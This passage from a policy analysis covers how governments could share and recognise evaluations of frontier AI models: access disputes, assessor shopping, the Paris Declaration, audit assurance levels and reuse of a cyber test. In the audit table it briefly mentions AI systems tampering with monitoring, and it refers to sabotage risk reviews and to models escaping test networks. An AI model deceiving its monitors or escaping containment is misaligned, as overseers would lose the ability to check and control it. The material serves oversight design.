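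Nobody has published the date of the original request. Butcher places it in September and writes that it prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1, which would put it in the first nine days of the month. But the senior official described a standing policy, so there may have been no single request. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that UK AISI regained access after 17 days, but that is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, and the real interruption was probably longer. If the institute got no access to Mythos 5.1 until the reversal, it waited at least 32 days.

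It is also unclear how free the companies were to refuse. Politico and Reuters wrote that the White House "asked", while Butcher wrote that it "ordered". After the directive in June, a company might reasonably have treated any request as an order. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* describes a similar ambiguity about the lists of partners allowed to use the most advanced models. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

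The American reasoning has some merit. If a new model can break into government networks, officials will want to secure those networks before more people can use it. But a friendly government's testers are a small, careful group, and they might find a danger that the American testers missed. UK AISI can test the model after release like any other customer, but any problem it finds will already have reached users, and the public version's safeguards may hide what the model can do.

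### Who can insist on access

UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that giving it that power would take legislation. Without it, the institute needs the developer's consent, and events in September showed that it also needs at least the tolerance of the developer's home government. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can demand access to a model and fine a provider that refuses.

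| Tester | Basis for access | If the developer refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Office | AI Act | Fines, or restrictions on the model in the EU |
| UK AISI | Developer's consent | No power to compel |
| US testing centre | Agreements and a voluntary review before release | No general duty to take part, but the government can restrict exports |

Even the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got Mythos 5 only in September, three months late, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) adds that Brussels had negotiated for access. The AI Office could not enforce its powers until 2 August, after most of the delay had passed, so the next case should be a fairer test of those powers.

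The AI Office can also use its powers to learn about tests run by others. Bot Mutiny reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic covered "external evaluation" among other subjects. The Office might therefore obtain a British report from the developer even if UK AISI could not send it.

These powers work because developers want to sell in the EU. They are much weaker for a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic at first offered only to American organisations. If the US banned the export of a model and the EU demanded access to it, the developer could not obey both and would probably keep the model out of the EU. A British law on access would have the same weakness, and Britain is a smaller market.

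*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams in developers' offices. This would reduce the risk of leaks, since the transcripts could stay on site. But the offices would usually be in California, so the plan would still depend on American goodwill.

Anyone can download the parameters of an open model, so a laboratory in Nairobi can test one without asking permission. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reports that the American review before release covers only closed models. Such easy access is one reason open models suit joint testing, but the most capable models, which governments most want to test, are closed.

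### Lenient assessors

Developers have a reason to look for a lenient assessor, but choosing among assessors can distort the result even if all of them are equally strict. Take again the law with a 20% threshold for hacking tasks, and a model whose true rate is 22%. A laboratory that draws 100 independent tasks will count fewer than 20 successes, and so wrongly pass the model, about 28% of the time. If the developer hires n such laboratories and shows the regulator only the best report, the probability of at least one wrong pass is

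P = 1 − (1 − 0.28)^n

With three laboratories this is about 62%, and with five about 80%, even if nobody cheats or lowers a standard. A mutual recognition agreement makes this easier because it increases the number of laboratories whose reports count.

The AI Act partly prevents this for high-risk systems by barring applications to two notified bodies at once. For general-purpose models, regulators could require developers to register each outside test before it starts and later disclose all the results. Regulators could also assign the laboratory themselves, at the developer's expense. Assigning laboratories would be the stronger remedy, but it requires enough competent ones to choose from.

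Certification can exclude the worst assessors. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want UK AISI to help write requirements for private testing firms. UKAS, Britain's accreditation body, could then certify firms against those requirements. They also suggest that UK AISI's free testing software, Inspect, which several other national institutes already use, could become the industry standard. Common software would make it easier to rerun a test that gave a suspicious result, though a lenient assessor could still choose easy questions.

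### Who takes the blame

If a foreign laboratory passes a dangerous model and someone gets hurt, voters will blame the authority that let the model onto their market. The laboratory answers to a different government and may not be answerable to any court in the country where the harm occurred. Repeating the test is therefore the safer choice for a cautious official, even when it wastes public money.

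The usual safeguard is to let each country's authority keep the final decision, as the medical device programme does. But a bad report can still lead the authority to make a bad decision that damages its reputation. An agreement should also require the foreign tester to report a mistake within a few days of finding it, and let the receiving authority suspend recognition immediately. Officials would probably rely on a foreign report more readily if they could show afterwards that they had checked a sample of the transcripts.

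A government may hesitate to publish a damaging finding about one of its most valuable companies, and an institute that needs a developer's consent for access may hesitate to upset that developer. Such pressure does not always prevent publication. UK AISI published its concerns about Mythos 5 in August while it still relied on Anthropic's goodwill. The best protection is probably to have a second institute repeat part of the test, especially if that institute has a legal right to access the model.

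### Disagreement about harm

Countries may also agree on the facts but disagree about whether they amount to harm. The British and American governments already differ on how strictly to regulate AI. Butcher reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue common safety standards, while President Trump has argued that American developers should largely regulate themselves.

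Martino Lena argues that developers make similar choices when they decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that they don't have to disclose these as choices. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these decisions visible without prescribing them. A foreign authority could then see, for example, that a developer had tested whether a model would help with bioweapons but stopped after one week, or had not treated political persuasion as a harm.

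This would be useful and easier than negotiating a common definition of safety, but it would not resolve the disagreement. A country that regards mass political persuasion as a serious danger would still have to test for it or pay someone else to do so.

### High trust: Britain and Canada

On 13 October, two days after the Telegraph's report, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership on AI security that they had begun in May 2024. Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) lists three areas of work:

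- developing standards together, to "enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices"
- sharing information, with sensitive reports going through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States
- regular exchanges about what the most capable models can do and how to evaluate them, and "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations

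The second item could let a Canadian official with the right clearance read UK AISI's classified reasons for considering a model dangerous, instead of receiving only its conclusion. Staff exchanges would also help, because a Canadian who has spent six months in a British laboratory knows how carefully its staff work.

Even so, neither country has promised to accept the other's test results; the word "recognition" refers to security practices. More than two years after the partnership began, the two governments are still only exploring coordinated evaluations. If these two allies are moving this slowly, an agreement among dozens of countries is a long way off.

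The partnership also can't supply the models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American, so Britain and Canada can share only what they learn from models that others let them test. The United States also belongs to the Five Eyes, but it still withheld models from Britain.

### Low trust: the United States and China

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI safety. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that their countries' rivalry leaves the talks vulnerable to suspicion about intent, access and verification. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in September the two sides agreed to continue talking and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Such a system is a sensible start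 because a country can act on a warning without accepting the other's judgement about any model.

American experts differ on how much more to share with China. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) argues that technical exchanges could help China develop AI faster. China's researchers would probably discover most of the same things eventually, but even a few months' lead could matter. RAND therefore considers it safer to discuss non-technical subjects, such as frameworks for managing risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), by contrast, counts approaches to testing for dangerous capabilities among the most valuable things the two countries could share.

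How much sensitive information countries reveal by sharing a test depends on which part they share. A description of what a test for biological risk should cover reveals little. The prompts and tools that get the best performance out of a model are more sensitive, because they also make the model more useful to whoever has them. A receiving authority needs these details to judge whether a foreign laboratory tried hard enough, and so whether its result is credible, but a rival is least likely to share them.

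Verification is meant to let one side check a specific claim without having to trust the other. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) examines how the two countries could do this. The first step is to turn a general goal into a claim that can be checked. For example, "Do not release models that help make bioweapons" is too vague, but an outsider could in principle confirm that "the developer ran these 200 tasks on this version before release, and the model solved fewer than ten."

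Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Roughly, the first could have inspectors examine a developer's records, the second could use cryptography to show that a particular model produced a particular result, and the third could use equipment in a data centre to record what the computers were doing. They note that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. They also want the two countries to develop the methods in ways both trust, since neither is likely to rely on a device that the other built alone.

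Better technology might not be enough to verify international AI agreements. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, acknowledges that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may hinder verification before the technical limits do. An American company might refuse to let Chinese inspectors see its records even if the inspection revealed nothing valuable, and its government might forbid it to agree.

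Verification would also give each side less than recognition does. It could convince Beijing that an American laboratory had run the 200 tasks on the released model, but Beijing would still have to decide for itself whether those were the right tasks and whether ten was a sensible limit.

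## Proposals for recognising part of an assessment

A government that would never accept another country's verdict on an AI model may still accept some of the work behind it. The proposals differ mainly in how much of its own checking the government would give up. The least demanding would only put foreign reports into a format that lets its staff compare them, while the most demanding would let a foreign certificate replace its own assessment.

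### A common format for reports

The STREAM reporting standard is close to a ready-made format. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025, *STREAM (ChemBio)*) developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It covers benchmarks that test whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. An evaluator reports the usual details of version, settings and uncertainty, as well as the type of questions and the scoring method. The report should also explain which results would have shown that the model was dangerous or safe, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed.

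Such details can change what a score means. In its report on the o3 model, OpenAI used a biology benchmark that it had changed from multiple-choice to open-ended questions to make it harder. A foreign official who knew only the benchmark's name might compare the score with results from the easier original.

With this format, authorities would not have to repeat a test just because the report left out a setting. The template is three pages long, so completing it would take little effort. Developers would leave sensitive details out of the public version and show them to an independent body, such as a safety institute, which would add a statement to the report.

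STREAM's main weakness is that it rates the reporting and not the test, so a bad test could earn full marks. McCaslin and colleagues expect STREAM to be fairly simple to extend to cybersecurity. To cover agents, the format would at least need extra entries for tools and token limits.

A single format may also not suit every law. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) discusses templates for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. Some countries care most about capability thresholds and others about human oversight, so the paper recommends modules that a developer can switch on for a particular country. Test reports could probably also have a common core with national annexes.

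### Shared tests and the Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026, a group of governments and companies promised both a common format and shared tests. President Macron hosted the meeting in Paris, and about 50 people joined by video. The text is in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and, with a longer list of countries, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Four of its promises matter for recognition:

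- Policymakers, researchers and developers will establish a common framework for evaluating the most capable models and managing their risks. Common standards, tools and methods will support it, with a focus on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.
- The signatories will publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations "in a standardized format to ensure comparability". They will also create a public repository, which could hold testing protocols, benchmarking tools and results.
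- Developers will support testing by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".
- Governments and companies will share timely information on serious incidents and work towards classifying them in the same way.

The signatories also see a role for the International Network in making results more comparable and more accessible to countries in different regions.

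The published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch version, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are on both lists, but the Japanese company Sakana AI is only on the Canadian one. The declaration remains open, so the lists may change again.

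The United States and China are on neither list. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google and Meta had not signed either, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. The US government, which had asked developers only weeks earlier to withhold models from British testers, has therefore promised nothing. The EU did not sign as an institution, although three of its members did. Its absence leaves a gap because its AI Office can demand access to models, and Singapore's absence leaves another because it led much of the joint testing.

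The declaration does not require any signatory to accept another's result. The closest passage commits signatories to safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", which concerns standards rather than results and leaves the choice to each authority. The declaration sets no deadline and does not specify the format. The French safety group CeSIA complained that it has no means of enforcement, and there are no shared limits on risk. The criticism is fair, but a common format could be useful without enforcement. The lack of a definition of "non-sensitive" is a more practical problem, because a signatory could publish its scores and withhold the transcripts needed to check them.

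Shared tests would spare each country the work of writing its own, but some group would have to write them. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three groups of countries that could do this. Like-minded governments would move fastest and have strong expertise, but their standards would have little legitimacy elsewhere. A worldwide committee would be slowest and have less expertise, but its standards would have the most legitimacy. A group that included both the United States and China would fall between the two on speed and legitimacy. The paper argues that the like-minded group is best for setting safety thresholds, which depend on how much risk a society accepts. The Paris signatories roughly resemble that group, but they do not include several of the countries with the most testing experience.

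A repository could also show who has checked which safety claims. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes that several countries' institutes jointly keep a register of audited claims. Each entry would name the auditing institution and any restrictions on the claim, and later audits could revise it. An official in Ottawa could then see that a British team had confirmed a claim about hacking, but only for a version without internet access.

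The main weakness of shared tests is that everyone may miss the same danger, so each country should also keep some secret tasks of its own.

The *five-step roadmap* on the OECD's AI policy site warns against standardising everything, and its first step is to balance standard tests with ones adapted to local languages, cultures and uses. It also recommends testing throughout a system's life, training qualified examiners and consulting people from many countries about the tests. The advice is sensible, but the roadmap does not specify which parts of a test should be standard, and governments are likely to disagree about that.

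### Accredited evaluators and levels of assurance

Several authorities could instead accept reports from the same approved evaluators, as regulators do in the single-audit programme for medical devices. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed such a system for AI, which they call frontier AI auditing. Independent auditors would use non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims.

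One proposal is for auditors to examine the whole company, because a good result for one model can be misleading. The company may also run a version with weaker safeguards for a particular customer, or use a more capable model internally.

Each audit would state one of four AI Assurance Levels. The level shows how much confidence a reader can have in the audit's conclusion, not how safe the company is, so an audit at the highest level could still find that the safeguards are very poor.

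| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Remote use of several versions, with the option of turning off some safeguards; a few internal documents | Abilities that need skilful elicitation; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2 (moderate) | Months | Some access to the model's internals; samples of training and test logs; interviews across the company | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
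| 3 (high) | Several years | Full access to models, training data, staff and decisions | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Completely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are rough estimates. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for developers of frontier models and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They did not consider levels 3 and 4 feasible yet. They count the evaluation group METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first level 1 audits.

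If audits came with a stated level, a foreign authority would know which conclusions it could rely on. Suppose a level 1 audit finds no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The authority would have little reason to repeat the same standard tests. But it should not conclude that the company follows its own safety rules, because a level 1 auditor mostly takes the company's word on this. At level 2, the auditor reproduces some of the company's own tests and verifies that the audited model is the one in use. An authority could therefore accept test scores from level 1 upwards, but findings about the company's conduct only from level 2. Level 4 is for governments that distrust each other, and Brundage and colleagues mention a possible agreement between the United States and China.

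Two auditors working at the same assurance level could still have worked under different conditions. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. They suggest describing access by how deeply evaluators could examine the model, what information the developer gave them and how much time they had. Reporting these conditions alongside the assurance level would help a foreign authority see why one audit found more than another.

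If five countries each commissioned a level 1 audit of the same developer, they would spend $1.5–3 million in total. Sharing one audit would save $1.2–2.4 million, minus the cost of any local checks. That is not much money for the largest developers. Saving evaluators' time is probably more important, because there are few qualified evaluators.

The shortage of evaluators is also part of the proposal's main weakness. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports that no criteria or institutions yet exist for accrediting AI evaluators. The few qualified people often come from the leading AI companies or work for them under contract. The paper suggests that evaluators periodically renew a professional certificate and be tested with practice cases hidden among their routine work. Brundage and colleagues want a body modelled on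 the one that oversees American accounting firms, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

National schemes may come first. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a framework in Singapore proposes a baseline set of required safety tests and, eventually, accreditation. If other countries follow with different criteria, accreditation bodies will have to compare those criteria before one country can rely on another's evaluators.

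### Joint tests and separate decisions

Authorities could also test a model together and then decide separately what to do about it. Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Ahead*, a policy brief from the University of Oxford, worked out what the EU AI Office and the British institute could share. They sorted the work into four groups:

- Collaborate: design and run tests of models that are already on the market, and research how to set risk thresholds.
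- Coordinate: agree on who tests which systems, and accredit the developers of evaluations in consistent ways.
- Communicate: exchange testing tools and interpretations of results.
- Stay separate: run tests that need sensitive information or special access to a model, and set thresholds that suit domestic priorities.

They put mutual recognition of evaluation results in the first group, but do not explain what the AI Office would have to accept. They suggest starting with a memorandum of understanding. They also recommend that both institutions interpret the same results separately when the method is uncertain. This seems an especially good idea, because it takes far fewer resources for two teams to read one set of logs than to run the test twice.

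With a joint test, the developer would have to arrange access only once, and a small institute could use a larger one's equipment. Each authority would keep its power to restrict the model.

The weakness is that the most valuable tests would often stay separate, because tests for dangerous abilities tend to need sensitive information. Tests of models already on the market also come too late to influence their release. But the brief dates from March 2025, when the AI Office had done no technical evaluations and the British institute had evaluated 16 models. The Office now has staff who test models and the legal power to demand access, so it could contribute more than the brief assumed.

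Pairs of countries can do this without waiting for the rest of the Network. The *five-step roadmap* mentions that South Korea and Singapore recently completed joint tests of whether AI agents leak data.

### Recognition of certificates

Faveri and colleagues go furthest, proposing that certification and accreditation connect countries whose AI laws differ. A company would get one certificate for its management procedures and another for its product, both based on the same standard. The international accreditation network would extend its recognition arrangements to AI, so that authorities abroad could trust the certifier. Governments would encourage companies to take part by favouring certified systems when they buy AI.

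Faveri and colleagues propose a small set of common standards to which each country could add its own requirements, so the countries would not need identical laws. They compare this with the internet's basic protocols, which let very different networks connect by standardising only what is necessary.

This would save companies the most, because they would not have to repeat any assessment that the common standards cover. But it would take years. In the report's five-year plan for governments, cross-border integration comes in months 36 to 60.

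The main obstacle to certifying the most capable models is that governments have not agreed on the pass mark a certificate needs. Certification is more realistic for products such as hiring software, once there are technical standards for them. Even then, the common part of the assessment might cover only what was easy to agree on, such as record-keeping, and not how large a gap between men's and women's scores is acceptable.

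Membership in the accreditation network is also weak evidence of competence in AI, because a country's accreditation body may have earned its membership through work with food or electrical laboratories. Qiao and colleagues nevertheless count membership as one sign that a country can cooperate on AI across borders.

### Reusing a cyber evaluation

Suppose the British institute gives a new frontier model 100 hacking tasks with its safeguards off, and the model solves 31. The institute then turns the safeguards on and makes 100 harmful requests in English, and the model helps with three. The AI Office receives the report, the settings and the full logs, and has to judge the risk in the EU.

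| Part of the evaluation | Can the AI Office reuse it? | What the Office would still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks and test environment | Yes | Add some secret tasks; check its own internet settings |
| 31 of 100 tasks solved, safeguards off | Mostly | Confirm the model version, read some logs, retry some failed tasks |
| Three of 100 harmful requests answered, safeguards on | Only for English, and only if the EU product has the same safeguards | Test the EU product in other languages |
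| Any conclusion about whether the risk is acceptable | As an opinion | Apply the AI Act |

The score with safeguards off is the easiest part to reuse, because a computer network in Warsaw works much like one in London. Attacks that involve deceiving people are an exception, because a model that writes convincing emails in English may write clumsy ones in Polish, or the reverse. The Office would need its own test of those attacks.

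Reading a sample of logs is a cheap way to check the British scoring. If the institute scored ten of the 100 tasks wrongly, the probability that 20 randomly chosen logs include none of those ten is

P = C(90, 20) / C(100, 20) ≈ 0.095

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k logs out of n. The Office would therefore have about a 90% chance of coming across at least one error. With only five errors, the chance would be about 68%.

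To check the elicitation, the Office could give its own staff ten of the 69 failed tasks and let them improve the prompts and tools. If the staff solved four, the Office should treat the British score as too low and run a larger test.

The Office could also reuse evidence about the test environment. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that teams sharing an environment should be able to rely on earlier checks of its safety controls and examine only what differs in their own test. If the British had shown that a model could not get out of their simulated network, the Office could rely on that finding, but it would still have to check any connection it had added. The paper acknowledges that researchers have yet to work out how a team can tell which earlier findings still apply.

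The safeguard results are much harder to reuse, because they depend on the product and the language. The Office would therefore have to send harmful requests to the product that Europeans use, in at least several of the EU's 24 official languages. It could translate the British requests instead of writing new ones, but native speakers should check the translations and the answers.

The Office would still make the entire legal judgement. It would have to decide whether solving 31 tasks puts the model in a tier that the developer considers unacceptable, whether that tier is defensible, and whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. The British report could inform all three decisions, but the institute did not test the model against EU law.

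How long the British work stays useful depends on what the developer changes. A new filter would affect the safeguard results but not the score of 31 tasks solved out of 100. Further training, or a new tool that helps the model break into networks, would make that score out of date as well, although the Office could rerun the same tasks to get a new one.
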